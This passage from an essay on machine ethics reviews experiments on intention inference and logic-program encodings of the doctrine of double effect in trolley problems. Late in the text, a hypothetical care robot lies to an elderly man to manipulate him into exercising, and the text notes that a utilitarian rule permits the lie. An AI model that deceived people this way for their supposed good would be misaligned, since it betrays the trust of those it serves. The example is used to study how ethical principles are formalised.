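The judgment of Switch depends heavily on the fourth conversion rule. The chain of causes in the story is equally compatible with an agent who has always wanted the man on the side track dead and who foresees, without caring, that five strangers will live. The trunk of that agent's tree ends in the homicide, with the rescue on a branch, so his act is impermissible under double effect. The story fits both this plan and the plan to save the five, just as the words of the telescope sentence fit two structures.

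Mikhail proposes that readers choose between the plans using a presumption of innocence. If an act has a good effect and a bad one, they assume that the agent intends the good one until they learn otherwise. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, in *Presumed Innocent?* (2018), point out that rival theories need the same assumption. For example, Greene's diagrams of how people represent these dilemmas all show saving lives as the agent's goal, but don't explain how people know this.

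To test the presumption, Levine and colleagues recruited 180 adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 169 who passed an attention check. Everyone read a version of Switch in which a man called Hank throws the switch. One group learned nothing about his intention, another learned that he meant to save the five, and a third learned that he meant to kill the one. Participants then said whether it was permissible for Hank to throw the switch and chose between two explanations of why he did it.

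| What the story states about Hank's intention | Participants | Chose "to save the five" | Judged the act permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| He meant to save the five | 54 | 98.1% | 77.8% |
| He meant to kill the one | 55 | 32.7% | 49.1% |

The first two rows are nearly the same, as the presumption predicts. A conventional significance test can't support a prediction of no difference, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference" by about 15 to 1 for the answers about intention, which is strong evidence, and by about 4 to 1 for the answers about permissibility, which is moderate evidence.

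Readers may not presume anything and may instead infer Hank's intention by counting deaths. Someone who wanted to kill people would have left the switch alone and let the trolley hit five, so throwing it suggests that Hank wants to save lives. Levine and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and designed a second experiment to test it, with one person on the main track and five on the side track. Throwing the switch now kills four more people than leaving it alone, so a reader who only counts deaths should conclude that the agent meant to kill. Across their studies, they report support for the presumption from both adults and preschool children.

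The bottom row of the table fits the theory less well. Of the 55 people in that group, 37 accepted that Hank had acted in order to kill, which double effect forbids. Yet 27 of the 55 judged the act permissible. Even if those 27 included all 18 people who still thought he meant to save the five, at least nine people must have accepted that Hank meant to kill and still judged the act permissible. They may have been judging the act rather than Hank, since throwing the switch is a good idea whoever does it. If so, some people's verdicts depend on the causal structure alone, which is closer to Thomson's vanishing test than to Mikhail's rules.

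In some stories, people do the opposite of presuming innocence. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, and most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the side effect is a benefit instead, most people don't say he brought it about intentionally.

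Munneke and Szymanik ran variations on this story with 241 Americans, who rated from 0 to 100 how far the agent intended the harm. The average was 80 when he severely hurt the environment and 73 when he destroyed one tree. A presumption of good intentions should produce low ratings in both cases, because the harm contributes nothing to the profits. The researchers also varied whether the agent cared about the damage and found no effect, so his indifference doesn't seem to be what overturned the presumption. Mikhail could answer that people were using "intend" in the lawyer's broad sense, which includes what an agent knowingly causes. That would explain the high ratings, but not why people stop using the word this way when the side effect is good.

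Neither set of results tests whether readers treat the collision in Loop as intended on the grounds that the agent needs it. The judgment of Loop depends on this step, and Kamm and her critics disagree about it. The presumption establishes only the agent's goal, which in Loop is to save the five.

### Did Mikhail fit the rules to the cases?

*Universal moral grammar* describes its method as Socratic. Researchers collect people's intuitions about carefully chosen cases and look for principles from which the intuitions follow. Mikhail started from people's answers to Switch and Footbridge, so matching those answers is not evidence for the rules.

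The theory's rules were not invented for trolley problems, which counts in its favour. Courts had developed the law of battery long before Foot wrote about a tram, and Mikhail argues that the prohibition on battery applies far more widely. In *Any Animal Whatever*, he finds harmful battery in eight well-known examples from philosophy and psychology, including work with infants.

Mikhail uses this in replying to Greene, whose brain scans seemed to show that emotion drives people's answers to "personal" dilemmas. In *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, Mikhail (2011) observes that all but one of those dilemmas involve violent crimes or torts (civil wrongs). By his later count, 22 of the 25 describe battery or intentional homicide, two describe rape and one describes a failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 "impersonal" dilemmas contain a battery, and the rest include tax evasion, insider trading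 and vaccination policy. On this reading, the scans compared violence with a mixture of milder wrongs and hard choices, and the emotion is people's response to recognising a violent crime.

This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it leaves open whether the recognition or the emotion produces the verdict. It also extends the theory's range less than it seems to, because putting a case in a legal category after reading it doesn't predict what people will say about it. A label shared by 22 cases also can't explain why people tolerate some of these acts more than others. Readers are deeply divided about Crying Baby, in which people hiding from soldiers will all be found and killed unless a parent smothers a child. Transplant, in which a surgeon cuts up a healthy patient for organs, has the same label but horrifies nearly everyone.

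Physical contact is another rival explanation. Mikhail's tree for Footbridge records the shove as a separate battery, so his theory represents the feature that Cushman and colleagues found to matter most in the boxcar stories. But his rules do not use this feature. They classify both Drop Man and Footbridge as impermissible and cannot rate one as worse than the other.

### Is morality enough like a language?

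The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against Rawls that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but what people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong. He added that a good ethical theory can change someone's moral intuitions, while no theory of grammar will make an ungrammatical sentence sound right. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer also objected to treating common intuitions as the test of a moral theory.

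Mikhail replies to Hare and Singer that the grammar describes how people judge, which is a different task from deciding how they should judge. Such a description is enough for anyone who wants a program to reproduce human answers, including their mistakes.

His reply to Nagel uses Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is the speaker's actual use of it and can be affected by tiredness, distraction or a change of mind mid-sentence. A moral grammar would describe competence, so biased or careless verdicts wouldn't count against it. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, a later defence of the approach, relies on Rawls's idea of considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favour the use of their sense of justice and exclude the usual excuses for error.

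The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable in principle, but defenders of the theory can use it to dismiss almost any evidence against it. Mikhail's model gives each story one tree and one verdict, so a defender would have to treat order effects as performance errors. Such errors should shrink when people have time, training and nothing at stake, but order effects did not shrink among the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect.

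The analogy also leads Mikhail to write his rules in a form that suits grammar better than morals. Under these rules, an act has a given deontic status if and only if it has certain features. Munneke and Szymanik object that moral rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, we judge that a man who breaks into a pharmacy has done wrong, until we learn that he was stealing the only drug that could save his wife. Classical logic does not allow the first judgment to be withdrawn, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. Munneke and Szymanik therefore propose default logic, in which a bad act is impermissible unless there is evidence of an excuse, and finding such evidence later can cancel the verdict.

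Mikhail's theory already contains something like this in words. The presumption of innocence holds until evidence defeats it, and a battery is wrong unless the accused has a defence. The objection is to the formulas, which don't yet capture how the theory is supposed to work. This matters for a program, which has to work from the formulas alone, though a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

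### How much of the theory runs as a program?

Mikhail opens his 2009 paper by asking whether a computer could make moral judgments that match people's intuitions. He answers with a formal model on paper, with symbols for acts, times, causes and intentions. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, who automated a version of double effect in 2017, called Mikhail's treatment careful but said it was not formalised to a level that could be automated.

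The first conversion rules are the hardest to automate. Inferring a collision from the verb "kill" requires knowledge of trolleys, bodies and tracks. Mikhail describes what the reader must conclude but doesn't supply that knowledge in a form a computer could use. The last step is much easier, because once someone has drawn the tree, a few lines of code can check whether a battery is on the trunk.

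Others have tried to bring the theory closer to software. Luke Swartz's *Silicon at the Switch* is subtitled *A Computational Moral Grammar for Solving Trolley Problems*, which is what Mikhail's account calls for. The subtitle could describe a program that reads the stories or one that starts from finished trees, but only the first would carry out the conversion that the theory is about. Debellis (2018) turned universal moral grammar into an ontology, a vocabulary of concepts and relations that software can process. An ontology can represent battery as a kind of harmful contact and let a program draw inferences from that, but the program still needs a description of who touched whom.

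Before the programs that decide trolley problems by double effect can run, a person does the hardest conversions. That person reads the story, works out what causes what, and types it in.

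## How does a logic program decide a trolley case?

A logic program is a list of statements about what is true and what follows from what. A general-purpose reasoning engine draws the conclusions, so the programmer doesn't have to spell out the steps. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used this approach for the six trolley cases in 2007, but researchers had already tried using explicit rules to judge harm in court cases.

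### An early program for judging harm

In *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing* (1990), the psychologist Thomas Shultz describes Moral Reasoner, a program that works through four questions and is meant to simulate how ordinary people decide whether someone is to blame.

1. Cause: did the accused cause the harm?
2. Responsibility: was the harm an accident, was the act forced, was the harm unforeseeable, or did some unforeseen event intervene? Any of these excuses the accused.
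3. Blame: did the act do the victim more harm than good, and was it unjustified? A justified harm achieves a goal that outweighs it and that no less harmful act would achieve.
4. Punishment: how great was the harm, how much has the offender paid back, and how much has the offender already suffered?

The program receives each case as a list of features, such as "foreseeability: low". In one case, from Louisiana in 1947, a careless driver caused a collision that trapped and injured another man. A passer-by who came to help found a pistol on the floor and handed it to the injured man, who was delirious and shot the passer-by. The program classified the driver as negligent but cleared him of blame for the shooting because an unforeseen event had intervened, whereas the court had found against him.

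Moral Reasoner agreed with the final decision in 84% of 95 English and American court cases. It also agreed with 97% of 58 decisions that anthropologists had recorded in cultures without a written legal code. Those cases were simpler, and a typical one concerned a stolen pig. Shultz first ran the program without knowing the outcomes, but then used the results to fix inconsistencies in the rules, so the figures don't reliably show how well the program handles new cases. His significance test for the court cases compares the program's 80 agreements with coin tosses. A program that always output "blameworthy" might also beat coin tosses, but this can't be checked because Shultz doesn't report how many of the accused lost.

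He also reversed the output of one rule at a time to see which rules mattered. For most rules, this cut agreement with the courts to about 35%, but for the rules about intention, recklessness and negligence, agreement stayed at about 83%. Any one of these mental states is enough to show that a harm was not an accident, so when one rule failed, another usually made up for it.

Shultz did not try his program on trolley problems, where it would be weak at distinguishing Switch from Footbridge. Once it has ruled out an accident, it assigns the same blame whether the agent intended the harm or merely foresaw it. If the encoder enters that saving five outweighs killing one in both cases, the program clears the agent in both. To get different verdicts, the encoder would have to enter a different judgment for each case.

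### What an ACORDA program contains

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a program to apply the doctrine of double effect. They used ACORDA, a system that generates an agent's possible futures and then selects among them. An ACORDA program has five main parts.

A fact is a plain statement. `human(john).` states that John is human.

A rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. In `stop_train(X) <- on_track(X), heavy(X).`, X stands for anything and the comma means "and", so the rule is that anything heavy on the track stops the train.

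Default negation, written `not`, means that the program can't establish a statement. For example, `man_stand_sidetrack <- not empty_sidetrack.` puts a man on the side track unless the program can establish that the track is empty. A program can therefore draw a conclusion and withdraw it when somebody adds a fact. Munneke and Szymanik found that Mikhail's formulas lack this flexibility.

An abducible is a statement that the program may assume to derive its consequences. In the trolley programs, the abducibles are the agent's possible actions. The rule `expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.` makes throwing the switch available if there is a side track.

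An integrity constraint is a rule whose conclusion is `falsum`, a statement that can never be true. If supposing an action leads to `falsum`, the program discards that supposition.

For each available action, ACORDA assumes the action is taken and works out everything that follows. The result is a scenario, which logicians call an abductive stable model.

### Deciding Switch and Footbridge

In Switch, the facts are that there is a side track, that John is on it and that he is human. The agent, Hank, can throw the switch or watch. Watching leads to the ending `end(die(5))`, in which five people die. Pereira and Saptawijaya use three rules to encode the consequences of throwing the switch.

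| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).` | If Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns onto the side track. |
| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.` | If the trolley turns and a human is on the side track, one person dies. |
| `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).` | The five survive and N people die, but not through intentional killing. |

The label `ni_kill` stands for an unintentional killing, and `i_kill` stands for an intentional one. The program then decides the case in three steps.

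1. It generates the options. The constraint `falsum <- not observed_end.` requires every scenario to reach an ending, which leaves one scenario for watching and one for throwing the switch.
2. It strikes out intentional killings. The constraint `falsum <- intentional_killing.` removes any scenario whose ending contains `i_kill`. Neither scenario does, so both survive.
3. It selects the scenario with fewer deaths. Five people die if Hank watches and one dies if he throws the switch, so it removes watching.

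In *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, Pereira and Saptawijaya write the third step in only two clauses. The first removes a scenario in which N people die if another scenario saves them with fewer deaths. The second removes a rescue that kills at least as many people as it saves, so a tie favours doing nothing. In this version, the encoder can also change the number of people on the side track. With five there instead of one, the output becomes "watch".

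In Footbridge, the facts are that John is standing near the agent, Ian, and that he is human and heavy. If Ian shoves him, John lands on the track, stops the trolley because he is heavy, and dies because he is human. This clause supplies the ending:

`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).`

The program labels John's death `i_kill` because he is human and stops the trolley. A matching clause for inanimate objects uses the label `ni_kill`. The second step then removes the shove, which leaves watching as the only option, so the program never compares five deaths with one.

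In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira later compared these two filters to the two systems in Greene's account of moral judgment. They matched the ban on intentional killing to a quick intuitive reaction, and the count of deaths to slower deliberation. But both filters are logical tests, and the program has nothing resembling a feeling.

People were asked whether throwing the switch was permissible, whereas the program selects the best option. If the permissible scenarios are those that survive the third step, then watching is impermissible in Switch, although Mikhail's rules treat throwing the switch as permissible but not obligatory. If they are instead those that survive the second step, then killing six people to save five is also permissible, provided that the killing is a side effect. Using only the second of the two preference clauses would give the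 intended answers, because it removes rescues that kill too many people but never removes doing nothing.

### The results for the six cases

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran several variants of Footbridge and Loop to see how flexible their moral rule was. Most variants add a rock that could stop the trolley in the man's place.

| Case | Left after the ban on intentional killing | Left after the preference |
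|---|---|---|
| Switch | Throw the switch; watch | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge (a): man and rock both nearby | Shove the rock; watch | Shove the rock |
| Footbridge (b): either a man or a rock nearby | Watch, man nearby; watch, rock nearby; shove the rock | Watch, man nearby; shove the rock |
| Loop (a): man on one loop, rock on another | Turn the trolley towards the rock; watch | Turn the trolley towards the rock |
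| Loop (b): either a man or a rock on one loop | Watch, man on loop; watch, rock on loop; turn the trolley towards the rock | Watch, man on loop; turn the trolley towards the rock |
| Loop (c): triple effect | Watch, loop empty; watch, man on loop; throw the switch, loop empty; throw the switch, man on loop | Watch, loop empty; throw the switch, man on loop |
| Man-in-front | Throw the switch; watch | Throw the switch |
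| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw the switch; watch | Throw the switch |

In Footbridge (a), Ian can shove either John or the rock. The program removes the scenario in which he shoves John and selects shoving the rock, because then nobody dies. If the program had simply banned shoving, the five people on the track would have died. The person encoding the case only had to add the facts about the rock and a rule for inanimate objects.

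Footbridge (b) is harder to model. Two rules state that John is nearby if the rock is not, and that the rock is nearby if John is not, so ACORDA generates scenarios for two different worlds. But the usual preference compares every scenario with every other, so the scenario of shoving the rock would eliminate the scenario of watching, even in the world where there is no rock. Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced this preference with one that removes any scenario in which five people die while a rock is nearby. The new preference gives the right answer here but would be no use in a case without a rock.

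### Loop under triple effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, the program treats Loop like Footbridge. The trolley slows because it hits a man, so the program counts his death as intentional and rules out turning the trolley towards him.

To represent Kamm's distinction between "because" and "in order to", Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote Loop (c), in which the loop either has a man on it already or is empty. If it is empty, the agent can throw the switch and then shove a man onto it. An ending in which the trolley hits a man who was already there gets the label `standing_hitting`. If the agent put him there, the label is `placing_hitting`, and only this one counts as intentional killing:

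`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).`

The program therefore allows the agent to throw the switch when a man is already on the loop, but not to shove a man onto an empty loop. ACORDA can also check whether a statement holds in a scenario without supposing any further action. The program can use this check to confirm that a man already on the loop is there when only the switch has been thrown, but if the loop is empty, it has to suppose a shove as well.

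This reduces Kamm's distinction to whether the agent puts the victim in the trolley's path, which is narrower than what she meant. She also forbids the extra push, but the published constraint would not rule it out, because nobody places the man on the loop in that case. The encoder would have to invent another label.

The new endings also don't contain a number of deaths, so the published preference clauses can't compare them. Pereira and Saptawijaya don't print the rule that produced the last column for this variant.

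### How much of the work does the encoder do?

Pereira and Saptawijaya report that their results comply with what most people say in experiments. The double effect version matches all six verdicts in the summary by Mikhail that they used, which lists Loop as impermissible. But they had defined an appropriate decision as one that agrees with the majority in following double effect, and they wrote the encodings to produce such decisions. The match shows that the programs work as designed, which is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new case. If people instead judge Loop permissible, as 56% did in the Harvard survey, the triple effect version fits and the double effect version does not.

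Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) raise a more serious objection in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*. They argue that the encoder tells the program whether a killing is intentional, so the program does not do the moral reasoning it is supposed to model. Nothing in the conditions `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`, they argue, shows whether a killing is intentional, and the same conditions could just as well lead to the opposite label. They also object that each new case needs a new program.

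The objection is right about Switch. The program could not work out from the encoding that John's death is a side effect, because the encoder wrote `ni_kill` into the ending. Changing this to `i_kill` would make the act impermissible, even though the tracks, the trolley and John would stay the same.

The other five cases, apart from Loop (c), share a pair of clauses that derive the label from whether a human or an inanimate object stops the trolley. The program does infer something in these cases, but its test is only a rough substitute for checking whether the harm is a means. It is not much better than searching the stories for the statement that the heavy object is a man.

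Man-in-front shows how the substitute can fail. The encoding has a rock on the side track and a man, Jack, in front of it. It doesn't specify that Jack is also on the side track, as he is in the story, or that he is heavy. If those two facts were added, the program would conclude that Jack slows the trolley, label his death as intentional and forbid the act. But the rock would still save the five if Jack vanished, so his death would still be a side effect by Thomson's test. The program gets this case right partly because the encoder left out a fact from the story.

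The shared clause also doesn't require the person who stops the trolley to be the one who dies. Suppose a guard stops the trolley by pulling the brake, and a passenger falls and dies. If the encoder recorded the guard as the thing that stops the trolley, the program would classify the passenger's death as an intentional killing.

A naming error can change a logic program's verdict. In the printed code for Loop (b), the endings contain `save(5)`, but the constraint against intentional killing applies only to endings that contain `save_men`. A human reader understands both names in the same way, but the reasoning engine treats them as unrelated symbols. As printed, the constraint would have no effect, and the program would not rule out turning the trolley towards the man. In the published results the program did rule this out, so Pereira and Saptawijaya presumably ran a version with consistent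 names.

The encoder must therefore still apply most of Mikhail's conversion rules, while the program links the causes and applies the final rule. Shultz had already acknowledged a similar limitation in Moral Reasoner, where the programmer translated each case by hand. He thought people probably encode some cases very differently and so reach different conclusions. This may partly explain why people disagree about Loop. If one reader mainly notices that the trolley turns away from the five, and another that a man's body slows it down, a program with a single encoding can't represent their disagreement.

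Pereira and Saptawijaya can reply that they were building a toolkit for expressing whatever moral rules a user chooses. The programs are declarative, meaning the encoder states the facts and rules and the engine works out what follows. Much of the code is reusable. Watching has essentially the same encoding in every case, the constraint against intentional killing applies to every case under double effect, and the preference for fewer deaths needs only two general clauses. To switch to triple effect, the encoder redefines `intentional_killing` and gives the endings new labels.

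In their later survey, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that they modelled each case individually and that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules for that case. They say they want to show that logic programming can express different moral viewpoints, not to defend any of them. ACORDA succeeds at that, but it is much less useful for understanding how people judge, because the hard part is working out which killings are intended as means, and the reusable rules take that as given. Pereira and Saptawijaya later added a counterfactual test for this, which checks whether the five would have survived without the harm.

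### When the outcome is uncertain

These encodings treat the outcome of each act as certain, but people don't always believe that a man's body would stop a trolley or that all five would die without help. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, therefore combines this kind of program with P-log, a language for calculating probabilities.

In their version of Switch, the five people may help one another off the track. Each of them has a 60% chance of getting help. Anyone who gets no help is certain to die, and anyone who does get help still has a 40% chance of dying. The chance that a given person dies is therefore

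0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

The model treats the five deaths as independent, so the chance that all five people die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five deaths to get about 0.54 and compares it with the one death that throwing the switch would cause. Since 0.54 is less than 1, the program outputs "watch".

If someone who gets help has a 60% chance of dying instead of 40%, each person's overall chance of dying rises to 0.76, and the chance that all five die rises to about 0.254. Five times 0.254 is about 1.27, which is more than 1, so the output changes to "throw the switch". This change happens when the chance that all five die passes one in five.

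This calculation leaves out every outcome in which some of the five die and others escape, so it treats even four deaths as no loss. That is why the program outputs "watch". With a 64% chance of death each, the average number of deaths is 5 × 0.64, or 3.2, well above 1. Even if help always worked, two of the five would die on average, because each has a 40% chance of getting none. A program that counted all expected deaths would therefore always throw the switch in this example.

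Han and colleagues also changed Footbridge so that the man might land near a switch, survive and turn the trolley away. He might also take revenge on Ian. The program scores each outcome, multiplies the score by the outcome's probability, and selects the act with the higher total. Five deaths score −5, and revenge scores −10. With one set of probabilities, the program outputs "shove" if a surviving man has a 1% chance of taking revenge, and "watch" if the chance is 20%.

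This encoding has no constraint against intentional killing, so the program uses only the scores to decide whether Ian should shove the man. Han and colleagues accept that double effect would forbid the shove but argue that triple effect permits it, because Ian hopes that the man will survive and throw the switch. They present the system as a proof of principle and do not compare these outputs with people's answers.

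In a third example, a jury must decide whether Ian shoved the man on purpose or bumped into him by accident. Nobody saw it happen, so the program bases the probability that he did it on purpose on whether he was running and whether the bridge was slippery. If neither was true, the probability is 97%, which is above the program's 95% threshold for a guilty verdict. If both were true, the probability is 5% and the verdict is "not guilty". The program gives no verdict when the probability is between 60% and 95%. The encoder supplies the probabilities for each combination of evidence, just as the encoder of the earlier programs supplied the labels for intentional killing.

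## Can a program work out for itself what is a means and what is a side effect?

A program can derive the distinction from a causal description of the case, and researchers have published several methods for this. Most remove something from the description, such as the man or the collision, and check whether the five still survive. These tests leave less to the encoder than ACORDA did, but their results still depend on which event the encoder treats as the harm.

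### Deleting the victim

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses a test much like Thomson's. Its program deletes the victim from the description and checks whether the rescue still follows.

The description is in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a formal language with two layers. The lower layer, the event calculus, records which facts hold at each moment and which events start or end them. The upper layer adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

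Ordinary logic can't handle the upper layer safely, because it allows one name for a thing to replace another. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but not that Moe is the killer. Replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" would prove that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. ShadowProver, the reasoning engine that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use, avoids this by turning each statement about a mental state into a single symbol before it applies ordinary logic, so that names inside the statement can't be replaced.

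An act complies with double effect if it meets four conditions:

- F1: The act is not forbidden in itself.
- F2: The net utility of the act is above a chosen threshold.
- F3: The agent intends at least one good effect, which must be large enough to satisfy F2 without the others, and intends no bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, F5, is that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act. The program leaves this condition out because it requires reasoning about situations that don't exist.

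For F2, the program adds up the values of the facts that the act starts and subtracts the values of the facts that it ends, for every moment up to a chosen horizon. In the trolley simulations, a person's being dead is worth −1 and everything else, including survival, is worth 0. A rescue therefore adds to the total only if preventing a death counts as ending it, since turning the trolley doesn't literally end the deaths of people who are still alive. On that reading, when the act kills one person and saves two, each moment contributes −1 − (−2) = 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5. Since lives come in whole numbers, this threshold means that the act must save at least one more person than it kills.

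The removal test for F4 has three steps:

1. List everyone and everything named in the bad effect. For "the man is dead", that is the man.
2. Delete every statement that mentions anything on the list.
3. Check whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is a side effect. If it doesn't, the bad effect is a means.

In Switch, if we delete the man on the side track, the trolley still turns away and the people on the main track survive, so his death is a side effect. In Footbridge, deleting the man removes the only thing that would have stopped the trolley, so his death is a means.

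The printed formula for this test doesn't match the explanation beside it. The formula removes from the description every statement that doesn't mention the victim, leaving only those that do. This is presumably a slip in the notation, since the explanation describes the steps above.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and give an example of how it can mislead. If someone hits a window with a bat, the test deletes both the bat and the window, and deleting the window is enough to prevent the break. The test can also go wrong in a trolley problem. Suppose the agent asks a signalman to throw the switch, and the diverted trolley then kills the signalman. His death doesn't help save the five, but the test classifies it as a means because deleting him leaves nobody to throw the switch, and the five die.

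### Running Switch and Footbridge

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two of the 19 scenarios that Hauser and colleagues used. They put two people on the main track instead of five, because any number above one was enough for their purposes. These two stand at positions 4 and 5, and the trolley moves forward one position at each moment. In Switch, the trolley can turn onto a side track at position 3, and a third person stands further along that track. In Footbridge, the agent pushes the third person onto position 3 of the main track.

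| Case | Formulae in the description | Simulation without the act | Simulation with the act | Time to check F4 | Does the act comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s | Yes |
| Footbridge | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s | No |

Checking F1 and F3 for both cases took another 0.57 seconds. These short times don't guarantee that larger cases will be manageable, because no procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive.

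The program does not work out the agent's goal. The description includes an obligation to save both people on the main track, and a rule of the calculus turns an obligation the agent recognises into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they would prefer to derive the obligation from something more basic, but that supplying it is closer to experiments in which people are explicitly asked to save the group. Hauser and colleagues gave no such instruction and left readers to supply the agent's goal.

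Once the program has this goal, F3 does not distinguish the two cases. The agent intends the two people to live, and neither description implies an intention to kill the third. The shove fails only F4, and the other act passes every condition.

This is a problem for the doctrine of triple effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their system covers. They describe the doctrine as allowing harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it, which in their system amounts to keeping F3 and dropping F4. Turning the trolley in Loop would then be permissible, but so would the shove in Footbridge, which Kamm's doctrine forbids. They did not simulate Loop, where this problem would have appeared.

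F3 matters more when two agents do the same thing for different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with double effect. To check an existing system, a verifier therefore needs access to its intentions. If the system is a black box, the verifier can only ask it what it intends and trust the answer.

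They also sketch a simpler test for planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. An effect is a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good effect. The test works badly for Footbridge, where the agent's plan has only one action, the shove. No later action could depend on the harm, so the test would not count the harm as a means unless the person encoding the case also listed the trolley's movements as actions.

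*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) later added the missing fifth condition in two parts. The agent must want to be in a situation that offers a harmless and permitted action, and must believe that in such a situation it would not perform the harmful one. The program derived the first part in about 0.8 seconds and the second in about 8.4 seconds. Both derivations rely on a supplied rule that agents choose harmless actions when they can. The program therefore treats every agent as equally reluctant to do harm, including one who is glad of an excuse to kill.

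The second part is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if something were different. On their definition, "if A were true, B would be true" is provable if some selection of the known facts is consistent with A and, together with A, implies B. They illustrate this with the facts that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. Keeping only the first fact proves that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human, while keeping only the second proves that he would still be human. The definition allows both conclusions because it doesn't specify which facts to keep. A test for means has to be stricter, since it should change the harm and leave everything else unchanged.

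### Cancelling a single event

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, take a stricter method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their program checks whether the goal would have failed if the harm had not happened. If so, the harm is a means and the act is impermissible. The check has three steps:

1. Explanation: the program finds the action that accounts for what happened.
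2. Intervention: it makes the harm false, even if the harm's causes are still present, and leaves the other rules alone.
3. Prediction: it applies the rules again and checks whether the agent still reaches the goal.

They first apply this to two ways of ending a war. In terror bombing, the bombs kill civilians, the deaths terrify the enemy, and the terror ends the war. The war would go on without the deaths, so the deaths are a means. In tactical bombing, the bombs end the war by hitting a military target, and they also kill the same number of civilians nearby. The war would still end without those deaths, so the deaths are a side effect.

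Four statements are enough to encode Loop.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `sav <- hit.` | The five are safe if the trolley hits the man. |
| `hit <- tst, mst.` | The trolley hits the man if both are on the side track. |
| `tst <- div.` | The trolley is on the side track if the agent diverts it. |
| `mst.` | The man is on the side track. |

The intervention cancels `hit` while leaving the trolley and the man on the side track. The program can then no longer derive `sav`, so the collision is a means, and the act is impermissible under double effect. In Footbridge the shove causes `hit`, and saving the five again depends on it, so the result is the same. In Switch the first statement would be `sav <- div.`, because the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. Cancelling the collision doesn't affect them, so the act is permissible.

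This test also correctly classifies the signalman's death as a side effect, because cancelling the collision that kills him leaves him alive to throw the switch.

For triple effect, the program checks a second counterfactual, that the trolley would not have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. In Loop, the program can't explain a push that never happened, so it rejects the counterfactual and permits the act. If the loop is empty and the agent pushes a man onto it, the counterfactual is true and the act is impermissible. As in the ACORDA version, the verdict depends on whether the agent put the victim on the loop.

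Bentzen proposed another formal version of double effect in 2016. It represents actions, causes, intentions and utilities, and an act is permissible if a logical formula is true. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe HERA, a software library that checks such formulas. They installed it in a robot called IMMANUEL, which can explain its verdicts to people. HERA can also judge the same case by other principles, such as utilitarianism, so that a robot can hesitate or ask for advice when the principles give different verdicts.

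A HERA model consists of true-or-false variables, each with an equation for what it depends on. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. HERA's conditions for double effect are much the same as F1 to F4. A bad consequence counts as a means if it is a but-for cause of a good one. The total value of the consequences that the act causes must be above zero.

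For Switch, Lindner and colleagues need only two equations. The one man dies if the agent throws the switch, and the five die if the agent does not. The man's death is worth −1 and the survival of the five is worth 5, so throwing the switch scores 4. The encoder states that the agent intends to save the five. The five would survive even if the man's death were cancelled, because the agent has still thrown the switch. His death is therefore not a but-for cause of their survival, so the program permits the act.

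In a case without a trolley, the harm does turn out to be a means. A care robot tries to get an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it can't persuade him. He believes the lie, so he exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief is worth −1 and his health is worth 5. He would not have exercised without the belief, so the belief is a means to his health. Double effect therefore forbids the lie, although the utilitarian principle permits it.

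*Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) compared models of this kind with people's ratings of how difficult the dilemmas were. The models predicted that Switch would seem harder than a case in which the crew of a sinking boat can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. In Switch the victim would otherwise be safe, whereas the person on the boat would drown anyway. The ratings supported the prediction, but they don't show whether people agree with HERA's verdicts, because people weren't asked whether the acts were permissible.

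### Emptying the side track

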